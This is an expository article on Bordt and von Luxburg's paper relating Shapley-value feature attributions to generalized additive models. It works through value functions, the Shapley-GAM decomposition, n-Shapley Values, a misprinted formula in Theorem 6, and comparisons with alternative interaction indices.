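# "From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and Back" (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2023)

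## Shapley values and generalized additive models

*From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* is a paper in explainable machine learning by Sebastian Bordt and Ulrike von Luxburg of the University of Tübingen. They first posted it in September 2022 and presented it in April 2023 at AISTATS, a conference on artificial intelligence and statistics. Its main result is that Shapley values, a common way to score how much each input feature contributed to a model's prediction, are weighted sums of the terms of one particular additive decomposition of that model. If the model is already a sum of one-feature terms, which statisticians call a generalized additive model, the Shapley values equal those terms up to a constant, under a condition on how one treats unknown features.

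### Explaining a model or reading it

A model here is a function f that takes d numbers describing a case and returns one number. The inputs, or features, might be a loan applicant's income, debts and age, and the output the risk of default. Nobody can understand a large neural network by looking at it, or a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees. Some researchers therefore compute an explanation after training, called a *post-hoc explanation*. The relevant kind here is *feature attribution*, which gives each feature a number for its contribution to one prediction. Other researchers prefer to train only models that a person can inspect directly, called *interpretable* or *glass-box* models.

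The second camp has strongly criticized the first. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would equal the model and make the original unnecessary. An explanation can also reproduce a model's outputs but misdescribe how the model produces them. In Rudin's example of predicting re-arrest, age and criminal history correlate with race, so a rule based on race may approximate the predictions of a model that doesn't use race.

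Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP, the best-known attribution method based on Shapley values, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They start from almost the same premise as Rudin, that a simple model is its own best explanation. But they argue that complex models often reach the highest accuracy on large datasets, so people will use them and will need something simpler to interpret. Rudin answers that there is often no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability when the features are already meaningful, and reports that the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid.

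Bordt and von Luxburg show that one post-hoc method and one class of interpretable models share their mathematics. They call this a partial reconciliation and do not try to settle the wider debate. Bordt's doctoral dissertation, *Explainable Machine Learning and its Limitations* (2023), also presents the work as a case study of one such connection. The common ground may extend beyond this case, since Liu and Hiabu (2026) observe in *Beyond Additive Decompositions* that both camps mostly rely on writing the model as a sum of simpler pieces.

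### Value functions

To measure what a feature contributed, we need to know what the model would have returned without it, but most models cannot run with an input missing. A *value function* v(x, S) therefore defines the model's output at the point x when only the features in the set S are known. It is the prediction f(x) when S contains every feature, and normally the model's average output over the data when S is empty. For the sets in between, v can be defined in different ways, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, say this is often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution.

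Two versions dominate. *Observational SHAP* averages the output over the unknown features given the known ones:

v(x, S) = E[ f(Z) | Z_S = x_S ],

where Z is a random case from the data and the subscript S picks out the features in S. *Interventional SHAP* fixes the known features at their values and draws the rest from their own distribution, as if the two groups were unrelated:

v(x, S) = E[ f(x_S, Z_rest) ].

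Suppose the features are height and weight, and we know only that a person is two metres tall. The observational version averages over the weights of people who are about that tall, while the interventional version averages over everybody's weights. The two versions agree when the features are independent, but otherwise they generally differ, and so do the resulting Shapley values.

The practical effect is easiest to see in a feature that the model ignores. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model of five-year mortality on health survey data from 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but leaving out body mass index. Interventional SHAP gave body mass index a score of zero, while observational SHAP gave it some of the credit because it correlates with features that the model uses.

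They argue that either behaviour can be right, depending on the task. In a test on loan data, they ranked each applicant's features by score and then replaced them with their averages one at a time, in that order. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when the ranking came from interventional SHAP. In a second test, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a sparse linear model to it. The observational scores recovered more of the true genes. The interventional version is therefore better suited to questions about the model, and the observational version to questions about the process that generated the data. A known drawback of the interventional version is that it evaluates the model on combinations that never occur, such as a two-metre adult who weighs 40 kilograms. Most people who run the software get this version, because Kernel SHAP, a popular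 approximation algorithm, uses the interventional value function.

### The Shapley value

The economist Lloyd Shapley devised his formula in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. In the machine learning version the features are the players. Start with no feature known, reveal the features one at a time in some order, and credit each feature with the change in v at the moment of its arrival. The *Shapley value* of a feature is its average credit over all possible orders. Written over sets instead of orders, the score of feature i is

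Φᵢ(x) = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(x, S ∪ {i}) − v(x, S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The number of sets doubles with every added feature, so 20 features already require more than a million values of v, and software normally approximates unless the type of model allows a shortcut.

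The usual justification for averaging over orders is that no other rule satisfies a short list of requirements, which *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) gives as four axioms. The scores must add up to the prediction minus the average output (efficiency). Interchangeable features get equal scores (symmetry), and a feature that never changes v gets zero (dummy). A feature's score for a sum of two models is the sum of its scores for each model (linearity). The axioms determine the formula for a given v, but they don't determine which v to use.

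A small example shows the arithmetic. Let

f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + x₂ + 3x₁x₂,

where x₁ and x₂ are independent and each is −1 or +1 with equal probability. Because of the independence, observational and interventional SHAP give the same answer. The point to explain is (1, 1), where the prediction is 6.

The four possible inputs (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) produce the outputs 6, −2, −4 and 0. With nothing known, v is their average, 0. Knowing that x₁ = 1 leaves the outputs 6 and −2, which average 2. Knowing that x₂ = 1 leaves 6 and −4, which average 1. With both known, v is 6. Two features allow two orders:

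| Order | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ first, then x₂ | 2 − 0 = 2 | 6 − 2 = 4 |
| x₂ first, then x₁ | 6 − 1 = 5 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Average: the Shapley value | 3.5 | 2.5 |

The scores 3.5 and 2.5 sum to 6, the prediction minus the mean of 0, as efficiency requires. But neither score appears in the formula for f, and the credit to x₁ is either 2 or 5, depending on whether x₂ is already known. This difference comes from the product 3x₁x₂, without which the order in which the features become known would not matter.

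### Generalized additive models

The readable side of the correspondence is older than the current interest in explanation. Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, took the weighted sum of ordinary linear regression and replaced each weighted feature with a smooth function of that feature, estimated from the data:

f(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d).

Risk can now rise steeply with age and then level off, which a straight line cannot represent. However, the model still cannot represent an effect of age that depends on blood pressure. *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (Lou, Caruana and colleagues, 2013) therefore adds a small number of terms that each use two features.

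Bordt and von Luxburg cover all such models with one definition. A *generalized additive model (GAM) of order n* is a function that one can write as

f(x) = Σ f_S(x_S), summing over sets S of at most n features.

Each *component function* f_S depends only on the features in S. A component function of one feature is a *main effect*, and a component function of two or more is an *interaction*. The empty set contributes a constant, the intercept. "GAM" without a stated order means a GAM of order 1. The running example is a GAM of order 2, with main effects 2x₁ and x₂ and the interaction 3x₁x₂. Every function of d features is a GAM of order d, so calling a function a GAM of order n is informative only when n is small.

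Low-order GAMs count as readable because their components can be plotted. *DNAMite* (2024), a paper on survival analysis, defines a glass-box model as one that simple plots describe completely. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) points out that a main effect is a curve. An order-1 model with d features therefore consists of d curves and an intercept. A two-feature interaction needs a contour map or a heat map. The Explainable Boosting Machine (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, *InterpretML*, 2019) is a popular way to fit such models. Each of its components works as a lookup table, so the model makes a prediction by looking up the entries for, say, a person's age and income and adding them. For yes-or-no outcomes, the total is usually a log-odds, which a fixed function converts into a probability.

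In *BAM*, Koike (2026) fits a model with three two-feature components to the Titanic passenger records. For one passenger, the intercept is −0.010 and the components are 0.005, −2.012 and 0.097. They sum to about −1.92, which corresponds to roughly a 13% chance of survival, and it is easy to see that the second component largely determined the prediction.

Bordt and von Luxburg remark that people often consider orders 1, 2 and 3 interpretable. Order 3 seems generous, since no single flat plot can show a function of three features, and ten features allow 120 triples in addition to 10 main effects and 45 pairs. Koike finds problems even at order 2, where standard fitting methods often produce contour maps too jagged for a practitioner to check against what is known about the subject. Including pairs can make a model more accurate, but the gain varies a great deal between datasets. In Koike's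 tests of the Explainable Boosting Machine, going from order 1 to order 2 cut the error on a bike-sharing dataset by half, from 99.8 to 49.4. On a diabetes dataset, it moved the score only from 0.829 to 0.831, where 1 is perfect.

Seeing the whole model also does not answer every question about it. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) note in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* that a GAM shows directly how a prediction would change if a feature changed. But finding out whether the model would discriminate against a disadvantaged group in use requires a separate fairness measure, because the curves do not show this.

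### One function, many decompositions

An order-1 GAM has essentially one set of curves, because the only thing one can shift between them is a constant. Interactions destroy that uniqueness. The product x₁x₂ looks like a pure interaction, yet

x₁x₂ = (x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 1) + x₁ + x₂ − 1,

and the right-hand side has an interaction, two main effects and an intercept. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, give the general identity, in which any numbers α and β may take the place of the two 1s in the product, as long as the other terms change to match. Applied to the running example, it yields as many decompositions as one likes. Here are three, with the value of each piece at (1, 1) in brackets:

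| Intercept | Main effect of x₁ | Main effect of x₂ | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2x₁ (2) | x₂ (1) | 3x₁x₂ (3) |
| −3 | 5x₁ (5) | 4x₂ (4) | 3(x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 1) (0) |
| −3 | −x₁ (−1) | −2x₂ (−2) | 3(x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1) (12) |

Every row is an algebraically correct way to write the same function, which equals 6 at (1, 1). An analyst using the second row would report that the interaction adds nothing at this point, while one using the third would report that both main effects lower the prediction.

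Lengerich and colleagues show the same thing with yes-or-no features. Once one moves everything possible into the main effects, the logical operations AND and OR leave the same "exactly one of the two" pattern, with opposite signs, even though they look like different kinds of interaction. They also found contradictory interpretations of GAMs that they had trained on real datasets.

A unique decomposition therefore requires an extra rule. The rule they favour is the functional ANOVA. When the features are independent, it requires every interaction to average to zero over each of its features. Only the first row of the table meets this requirement. For any fixed x₂, its interaction 3x₁x₂ averages to zero over x₁ = ±1, while the interaction in the second row averages to −3(x₂ − 1). These averages depend on the data distribution, so the same function can have different main effects in two populations.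 A value function is another such rule, and Bordt and von Luxburg call the resulting decomposition the Shapley-GAM.

### The linear case

One piece of the correspondence was already familiar. For a linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b with independent features, Lundberg and Lee state that the Shapley value of feature i is

Φᵢ(x) = wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]),

the weight times the feature's distance from its mean, and they credit Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko with having noticed it earlier. The reason is short. Revealing feature i replaces wᵢE[xᵢ] with wᵢxᵢ and leaves the other terms alone, so the credit is the same in every order and the averaging has nothing to do. (Their statement also gives b as the starting value to which the scores are added, which is right only if the features have mean zero. In general the starting value is the average prediction.) With interventional SHAP the formula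 survives correlated features too, as Chen and colleagues note.

For linear models, the post-hoc scores already agreed with what one could read from the model itself. Bordt and von Luxburg extend this agreement to generalized additive models, where each feature's effect can be a curve of any shape, and they also cover models with interactions. Dropping the product from the running example leaves 2x₁ + x₂, for which the linear formula gives scores of 2 and 1 at (1, 1). The full model's scores are 3.5 and 2.5, and the linear formula cannot account for the extra 1.5 on each.

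## How a Shapley value is assembled from main effects and interactions

The extra 1.5 on each score is half of the interaction. At (1, 1) the product 3x₁x₂ equals 3, and the Shapley formula splits it equally between the two features. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that every Shapley value breaks down this way, into the feature's main effect and fixed fractions of the interactions that involve it. The value function determines these interactions, which algebra alone leaves open, as the three decompositions of the running example showed.

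### From a value function to a decomposition

Bordt and von Luxburg require the value function v to be *subset-compliant*, which means that v(x, S) depends only on the coordinates of x that belong to S, and equals f(x) when S contains every feature. Observational and interventional SHAP both use subset-compliant value functions.

A plausible rule can violate the second property. Suppose we know only a loan applicant's income, and we estimate the model's output by averaging it over the fifty people in the data who are most similar to the applicant in income, debts and age. Finding those people requires the applicant's debts and age, which we supposedly don't know, so v(x, {income}) would change with the applicant's age.

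Given a subset-compliant v, one can build the decomposition from the bottom up. The intercept is v with nothing known. The main effect of a feature is what knowing it adds to the intercept. The interaction of a pair is whatever remains of v once we subtract the intercept and both main effects:

f_ij = v(x, {i, j}) − v(x, {i}) − v(x, {j}) + v(x, ∅).

Larger sets work the same way. From v(x, S) we subtract the components of all smaller sets inside S, which comes to an alternating sum:

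f_S(x_S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) v(x, L), summing over all subsets L of S.

Theorem 4 of the paper states that these components add up to f and that each depends only on its own features. The first part holds by construction, because the components for subsets of S always add up to v(x, S), and v equals f when all features are known. The second part follows from subset compliance, because the sum for f_S uses only values v(x, L) with L inside S, so f_S cannot depend on any other feature. This decomposition, the *Shapley-GAM*, is the only one whose components add up to v(x, S) for every S, so v determines it completely.

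In the running example, v with nothing known is 0. If we know x₁ and average over x₂, the terms x₂ and 3x₁x₂ both average to zero and v is 2x₁. If we know only x₂, v is x₂. The main effects are therefore 2x₁ and x₂, and the interaction is

(2x₁ + x₂ + 3x₁x₂) − 2x₁ − x₂ + 0 = 3x₁x₂.

The Shapley-GAM matches the formula as written only because both features have mean zero. If x₁ were +1 three times out of four, its mean would be 0.5. The main effect of x₂ would then be 2.5x₂ and the interaction 3(x₁ − 0.5)x₂, even though the model had not changed.

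### Dividing the components among the features

For a single feature, Theorem 6 gives the Shapley value as

Φᵢ = fᵢ + ½ (sum of all pair interactions containing i) + ⅓ (sum of all three-way interactions containing i) + … + (1/d) f_all,

where f_all is the interaction of all d features. The reason goes back to the orders in which features become known. Since v(x, S) is the sum of the components inside S, a component enters v all at once, when the last of its features arrives, and that feature gets the whole credit. Each member of a trio comes last in a third of all orders, so each receives a third of the trio's interaction.

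For the running example this gives 2x₁ + 1.5x₁x₂ for the first feature and x₂ + 1.5x₁x₂ for the second:

| Point | Prediction | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 6 | 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 | 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 |
| (1, −1) | −2 | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 | −1 − 1.5 = −2.5 |
| (−1, 1) | −4 | −2 − 1.5 = −3.5 | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 |
| (−1, −1) | 0 | −2 + 1.5 = −0.5 | −1 + 1.5 = 0.5 |

The feature value x₁ = 1 gets a score of 3.5 in one case and 0.5 in another. Such differences appear as vertical spread in plots of Shapley values, which often show one dot per case, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its score on the vertical axis. The dots usually form a cloud around a trend. A main effect alone would put all cases with the same feature value at the same height, so the spread at a given feature value comes from interactions. Here, the two dots at x₁ = 1 lie 1.5 above and 1.5 below the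 main effect of 2.

Bordt and von Luxburg show the pattern on census data from California. Their classifier uses ten characteristics to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, basing each prediction on the 30 most similar people in the data. The Shapley values for age scatter widely around a curve. The scatter shrinks as they give separate scores to interactions of up to two features, then up to four, and finally up to ten, at which point each age has a single score.

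### Scores for groups of features

The *n-Shapley Values* span those extremes and give a score to every group of up to n features. At n = 1 they are the ordinary Shapley values, and at n = d they are the components of the Shapley-GAM.

The definition starts from an older measure, the Shapley interaction index, which Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens introduced in 1999. For a pair, one takes the change in v from learning both features, subtracts the changes from learning each one alone, and averages the result over the sets of other features that might already be known. Written in components, as in *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (2025), the index Δ_S of a group S is

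Δ_S = Σ f_T / (|T| − |S| + 1), summing over all sets T that contain S.

A pair's index therefore contains all of the pair's own interaction, half of every three-way interaction that includes the pair, a third of every four-way interaction that includes it, and so on.

Simply listing these indices next to the Shapley values would count the interactions twice. In the running example at (1, 1), the scores 3.5 and 2.5 and the pair's index of 3 sum to 9, but the prediction is 6. Bordt and von Luxburg correct for this with a recursion:

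Φⁿ_S = Δ_S, if S has n features;

Φⁿ_S = Φⁿ⁻¹_S + B_(n−|S|) Σ Δ_(S∪K), if S has fewer,

where the sum runs over all sets K of n − |S| further features. The multipliers B₁ = −1/2, B₂ = 1/6, B₃ = 0, B₄ = −1/30 and so on are the Bernoulli numbers, a classical sequence from number theory. Moving to order 2 thus introduces the pair's score of 3 and takes half of it from each feature, which leaves 2, 1 and 3. These are the components of f at (1, 1), and they sum to 6.

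The Bernoulli numbers keep the total equal to the prediction minus the mean at every order. Each new group adds its index to the total, so the corrections to the smaller groups inside it must cancel that amount. For a pair, this means 2B₁ + 1 = 0, so B₁ = −1/2. A trio contains three pairs, which B₁ corrects, and three single features, which B₂ corrects, so 3B₁ + 3B₂ + 1 = 0 and B₂ = 1/6. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) also note in *KernelSHAP-IQ* that no other multipliers would work. They call the same family k-SII.

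Bordt and von Luxburg also show what order 2 can add, using a model of California house prices. The model predicts a price of $454,000 for a property in San Francisco, and the ordinary Shapley values for latitude and longitude are both positive. At order 2, the positive score for latitude disappears, and the combination of latitude and longitude gets a positive score instead. This seems sensible, because we need both coordinates to know that the house is in San Francisco.

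### A product of three features

Intermediate orders can also mislead. Suppose f = x₁x₂x₃, where the features are independent and each is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and we explain the point (1, 1, 1). If any feature is unknown, the average output is 0. So v is 0 for every set except the full one, where it is 1. The Shapley-GAM therefore has a single nonzero component, the three-way interaction.

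| Order | Each feature | Each pair | The trio | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | | | 1 |
| 2 | −1/6 | 1/2 | | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

At order 2, each pair's index is half of the three-way interaction. Every feature belongs to two pairs, and subtracting half of each pair's index lowers the feature's score from 1/3 to 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6. The function has no main effects or pair interactions, but someone reading this explanation would conclude that each feature lowers the prediction on its own and that the pairs raise it.

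This is true of order 2 in general. An interaction of t ≥ 3 features enters the score of each of those features with the negative weight 1/t − 1/2. The California result is therefore ambiguous, because latitude may have no main effect in that model, or it may have a positive one that larger interactions cancel at order 2. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) makes a similar point about pairs, whose scores include contributions from larger interactions whenever the explanation's order is below that of the model's largest interaction.

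Raising the order doesn't steadily reduce the problem either. An interaction of ten features that equals 1 at the point we explain adds 0.1 to each feature's score at order 1 and −0.4 at order 2. A table in *InstaSHAP* (2025) gives the weights at order 3 as 7/20 for each feature, −7/18 for each pair and 1/8 for each trio. Over 10 features, 45 pairs and 120 trios, these sum to 3.5 − 17.5 + 15 = 1. The total is right, but none of the 175 scores corresponds to anything in the function. Bordt and von Luxburg describe the explanations as increasingly precise as n approaches d. They do reach the exact components at n = d, but the error in a single feature's score can grow before then.

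The same equal division always recovers the ordinary Shapley values from higher-order scores. In the three-way example, a feature's order-2 score plus half of each of its two pair scores is −1/6 + 1/2 = 1/3. The paper's plots are based on this. Each feature gets a stack of bars, one for each size of interaction, and the signed bars add up to its Shapley value. The plots show how much of a score comes from interactions of each size, but generally not which features interact.

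### A misprint in the general formula

Theorem 6 also gives a formula for n-Shapley Values of any order, and the printed version contains an error. It concerns the weight with which a component of more than n features enters the score of a smaller group S inside it. Writing a for n − |S| and m for the number of features in the component but outside S, the paper prints

C = Σ (a choose k) · B_k / (1 + m − k), for k from 0 to a.

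The binomial should be "m choose k", because the proof counts the ways to pick k features from the m outside S.

In the three-way example at order 2, a single feature has a = 1 and m = 2. The printed formula gives 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, and the corrected one gives 1/3 − 2 · 1/4 = −1/6, which agrees with the recursion. With 1/12, the scores would total 3/12 + 3/2 = 1.75 instead of 1. The coefficients in *InstaSHAP* also match the corrected version. The misprint appears in the preprint, last revised in February 2023, and in the copy with the conference footer on the website of Bordt and von Luxburg's group.

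The error doesn't affect the formula for ordinary Shapley values, where a = 0 and both binomials equal 1. The experiments should also be unaffected, because the authors computed their scores from the recursion. However, *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* refers readers to Theorem 6 for this conversion, and anyone who programs the printed formula will get wrong numbers for most orders above 1.

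### From a decomposition back to a value function

Theorem 7 covers the opposite direction. Take any way of writing f as a sum of components g_S, each depending only on its own features, and define

v(x, S) = Σ g_L(x), summing over all subsets L of S.

This v is subset-compliant, and its Shapley-GAM is the decomposition we started from. Choosing a value function is therefore equivalent to choosing a decomposition.

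One of the stranger decompositions of the running example has intercept −3, main effects −x₁ and −2x₂, and interaction 3(x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1). At (1, 1), the corresponding v is −3 with nothing known, −4 with x₁ known, −5 with x₂ known and 6 with both known. The interaction is 12 at this point, and each feature gets half of it, so the Shapley values are −1 + 6 = 5 and −2 + 6 = 4, compared with 3.5 and 2.5 before. They sum to 9, the difference between the prediction of 6 and the intercept of −3.

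The theorem guarantees only that a value function exists, and this one is a poor description of missing information. When no feature values are known, it returns −3, although the model's average output is 0. In practice, the theorem helps locate the source of a disagreement. If two analysts get different Shapley values for the same model at the same point, they are using different decompositions of the model, and each can write theirs down.

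### What was already known

Much of the mathematics is older than explainable machine learning. Shapley derived his formula in a similar way in 1953, as *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified O(n^2) Computation of Shapley Vectors* (2025) recounts. He first solved the simplest games, in which the value is 1 if every member of a given group is present and 0 otherwise, and then wrote every other game as a weighted sum of these. Economists call the weights Harsanyi dividends, and mathematicians call them the Möbius transform. For a fixed x, the weights are the values of the Shapley-GAM's components.

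Bordt and von Luxburg credit a 1997 paper by Grabisch with the single-feature formula for any individual value function, and note that Theorem 4 can be seen as an application of another result in the same paper. They add that Keevers (2020), Herren and Hahn (2022), and Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2023) independently rediscovered variants of the formula.

Two of these were concurrent with Bordt and von Luxburg's paper. Herren and Hahn connected observational SHAP to the functional ANOVA. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright presented *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* at the same conference as Bordt and von Luxburg. They started from the statistical side, with a constraint that singles out one decomposition, and showed how to obtain interventional SHAP values from that decomposition.

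Bordt and von Luxburg's main contribution is to treat the dividends as functions. A cooperative game assigns one number to each group of players, so its dividends are also numbers. In machine learning, each point x has its own game. Subset compliance ensures that a group's dividend, viewed across all points, is a function of only the features in that group, so one can plot these functions and compare them with the curves of a GAM. Bordt and von Luxburg also introduced the n-Shapley Values, although the order-2 version comes from Lundberg and colleagues (2020).

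### Three ways of removing a feature

The decomposition depends on how v handles the unknown features. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) organizes many explanation methods around this choice. Besides the two kinds of averaging in observational and interventional SHAP, it covers a third option, setting a removed feature to a fixed reference value called the *baseline*. Each option yields its own decomposition, which for the two SHAP versions is the Shapley-GAM.

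A baseline at the features' means gives the same result as the two SHAP versions if the features are independent and the function is linear in each feature separately. The running example satisfies both conditions, so setting unknown features to 0 gives 2x₁, x₂ and 3x₁x₂ again, even though neither feature can take the value 0. With a baseline of −1 for both features, the components at (1, 1) are instead −2, −4 and 12, and the Shapley values are 4 and 2. Apart from constants, this is the strange decomposition from the previous example, so a common way of removing features can produce it.

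Fumagalli and colleagues tested the effect of correlation with four normally distributed features and a target that depended on only three of them. They fitted a model with the correct terms and explained its prediction at the point where every feature equals 1. At a correlation of 0.9, the observational main effects were about equally large for all four features, including the irrelevant one. The baseline main effects did not change with the correlation.

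Their framework also sorts methods by how much of the interactions they include. A *pure* effect leaves them out, a *partial* effect such as the Shapley value includes a share, and a *full* effect includes every interaction that involves the feature. For x₁ in the running example at (1, 1), these are 2, 3.5 and 5. The 2 and the 5 are the credits x₁ received for arriving first and last in the Shapley calculation. Partial dependence plots, which show the average prediction as one feature varies, display pure effects. Occlusion methods, which blank out one input and record the change in the output, measure full effects. Both evaluate v on only two sets of features, so they take much less computation than an exact Shapley value.

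The three effects can differ in sign. Fumagalli and colleagues took a language model trained to rate film reviews and gave it the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The pure effect of "but" was negative, while its Shapley value was positive. At order 2, the pairs "bad"/"but" and "but"/"enjoyable" both had strongly positive scores, which fits the way "but" reverses the criticism before it.

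## When Shapley explanations recover an additive model

A Shapley value consists of a feature's main effect and fractions of its interactions. If the model has no interactions, only the main effect remains. Bordt and von Luxburg prove this in Theorem 8, along with a general version. If a model is a GAM of order n, its n-Shapley Values are the values of component functions that add up to the model. This always holds with interventional SHAP, and it holds with observational SHAP if the features are independent.

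The running example has order 2, and its order-2 scores matched the terms of the formula, but its ordinary Shapley values did not. Bordt (2023) gives a similar example in *Examples*, part of the documentation for the paper's software, using a function made up mostly of pair interactions. Plots of its Shapley values have no clear structure, while the order-2 scores reproduce the function as a GAM.

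### Why the larger components vanish

The n-Shapley score of a group of features is the group's own component in the Shapley-GAM plus weighted components of more than n features. The score therefore equals the group's component if the Shapley-GAM has no components that large. We have to prove that it has none, because the Shapley-GAM depends on the value function and could in principle contain larger interactions than the formula we started from.

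Suppose f is a sum of terms that each use at most n features, and let S be any set of more than n features. For every term, S contains some feature i that the term does not use. The component f_S is an alternating sum of v over the subsets of S, so we can pair each subset that lacks i with the same subset plus i. The two subsets have opposite signs in the sum, so the term's contributions cancel if revealing i does not change the term's average. The same argument applies to every term, so f_S is zero.

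With interventional SHAP, revealing feature i never changes the average of a term that doesn't use i, because the unknown features keep the same distribution whatever the value of i. With observational SHAP, revealing i can change the distribution of the features correlated with it, and therefore the average, so the theorem requires independence in this case.

At order 1, the recovered component is the model's own curve, shifted so that its mean is zero. If a GAM adds 0.3 to the risk of every 60-year-old, and its age curve averages 0.1 over the population, the Shapley value of age is 0.2 for every 60-year-old.

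From order 2 onwards, the explanation returns the components of the Shapley-GAM, which can differ from those in the model's formula by more than a constant. This happens in the running example when x₁ does not average zero. Such differences are also to be expected when comparing the scores with a fitted model's stored curves.

### Correlated features

Bordt and von Luxburg show with a small example that observational SHAP really does need independence. Let f = x₁ + x₂, where both features are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. Knowing x₁ makes ρx₁ the best guess for x₂, so v(x, {1}) = (1 + ρ)x₁, and likewise for x₂. The two main effects add up to (1 + ρ)(x₁ + x₂), which is too much. The Shapley-GAM therefore contains an interaction of −ρ(x₁ + x₂), although f has none. Half of it goes to each feature:

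Φ₁ = (1 + ρ/2)x₁ − (ρ/2)x₂.

The interventional score of x₁ equals x₁. With ρ = 0.8 and x₁ = 1, the observational score of x₁ is 1.4 when x₂ is 0, 1.0 when x₂ is 1, and 0.6 when x₂ is 2. A plot of the observational scores against x₁ would show vertical spread, which usually indicates an interaction in the model but here comes entirely from the correlation in the data.

### Inputs that never occur

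Interventional SHAP avoids this problem, but it evaluates the model on combinations of feature values that may never occur. Training does not ensure sensible predictions on such inputs, so one can object that those inputs should not affect an explanation.

The artificial combinations do little harm for an order-1 GAM, because each curve uses one feature and every value it receives comes from a real case. If a model has interactions, however, its outputs on the artificial combinations are used directly to compute the scores.

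Interventional SHAP is usually defended as describing the model, not the data. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal, and each is −1 or +1 with equal probability. The models x₁ + x₂, 2x₂ and 10x₁ − 8x₂ then agree on every input that occurs. At the input (1, 1), their interventional scores for x₁ and x₂ are (1, 1), (0, 2) and (10, −8), respectively, while the observational scores are (1, 1) for all three. The interventional scores correctly reflect each formula, and the differences between the formulas would matter if someone later changed one feature without the other. But those differences don't affect any prediction as long as the features stay equal.

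*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) expresses part of this reply as an axiom called Functional Null, under which a feature gets no credit if the function does not depend on it. The Shapley Taylor index, an alternative to n-Shapley Values, satisfies this axiom with the interventional decomposition but not with the observational one.

The functional ANOVA for dependent features can also recover an order-1 GAM even when the features are correlated, and it uses only the actual data distribution. It requires each component to be uncorrelated with every function of fewer of its features. For a main effect, this only means having mean zero, so the GAM's curves meet the requirement once we shift them to have mean zero. The decomposition therefore recovers the GAM when the decomposition is unique. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues,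 2026) gives an explicit formula for the components when the features are continuous.

Their result assumes that the data fill a box and that the density never falls below some positive minimum, so every combination of values must be possible. This excludes the cases that motivated the objection. In a companion paper, *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption for features with finitely many values. But if some combinations never occur, the decomposition may no longer be unique. For example, they note that if two yes-or-no features are always equal, one can assign the whole effect to either feature. So without artificial inputs, an explanation can recover a model's curves only as far as the data determine them.

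### When the order is too low

Few trained models are exactly additive, but some come close. Ferrere and colleagues found that, on a census dataset, main effects alone explained 91% of the variance in a boosted-tree model's output and 94% in a neural network's. In the categorical paper, main effects explained much less of the variance on other tasks, with 45% for a model of the board game Connect-4 and 0.3% for a model that classifies poker hands, where the value of a card depends on the others.

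If the model contains interactions above order n, an explanation of order n has to distribute them among its own terms. The four axioms determine a unique way to do this for ordinary Shapley values, but they allow many ways for higher orders, and researchers have proposed two main alternatives to n-Shapley Values.

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) gives each group of fewer than n features only its own component. It divides each larger interaction equally among the groups of n features inside it. The name comes from the Taylor series, which can be cut off at some order and completed with a remainder.

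*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) chooses the scores so that, for any set S of known features, the scores of all groups inside S add up to roughly v(x, S). It minimizes a weighted squared error over all sets S, and the sum must match v exactly when no features or all features are known. At order 1, this gives the ordinary Shapley values.

The table compares order-2 scores for products of three and four features, where each feature is −1 or +1 with equal probability and we explain the point where all are 1:

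| Function | Score | n-Shapley Values | Faith-Shap | Shapley Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂x₃ | Each feature | −1/6 | −1/6 | 0 |
| | Each pair | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ | Each feature | −1/4 | −1/5 | 0 |
| | Each pair | 1/3 | 3/10 | 1/6 |

Each method's scores add up to 1 for both functions, but only Shapley Taylor correctly assigns the functions no main effects. Tsai and colleagues object that it favours the largest groups at the expense of the smaller ones. This is a drawback for interpreting the pair scores, which absorb everything above order 2, but an advantage for someone interested mostly in main effects.

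Theorem 8 applies to all three methods because, for each group, they return the group's own component plus weighted components of order above n. The methods agree whenever n is high enough, so the recovery property is not a reason to prefer one of them.

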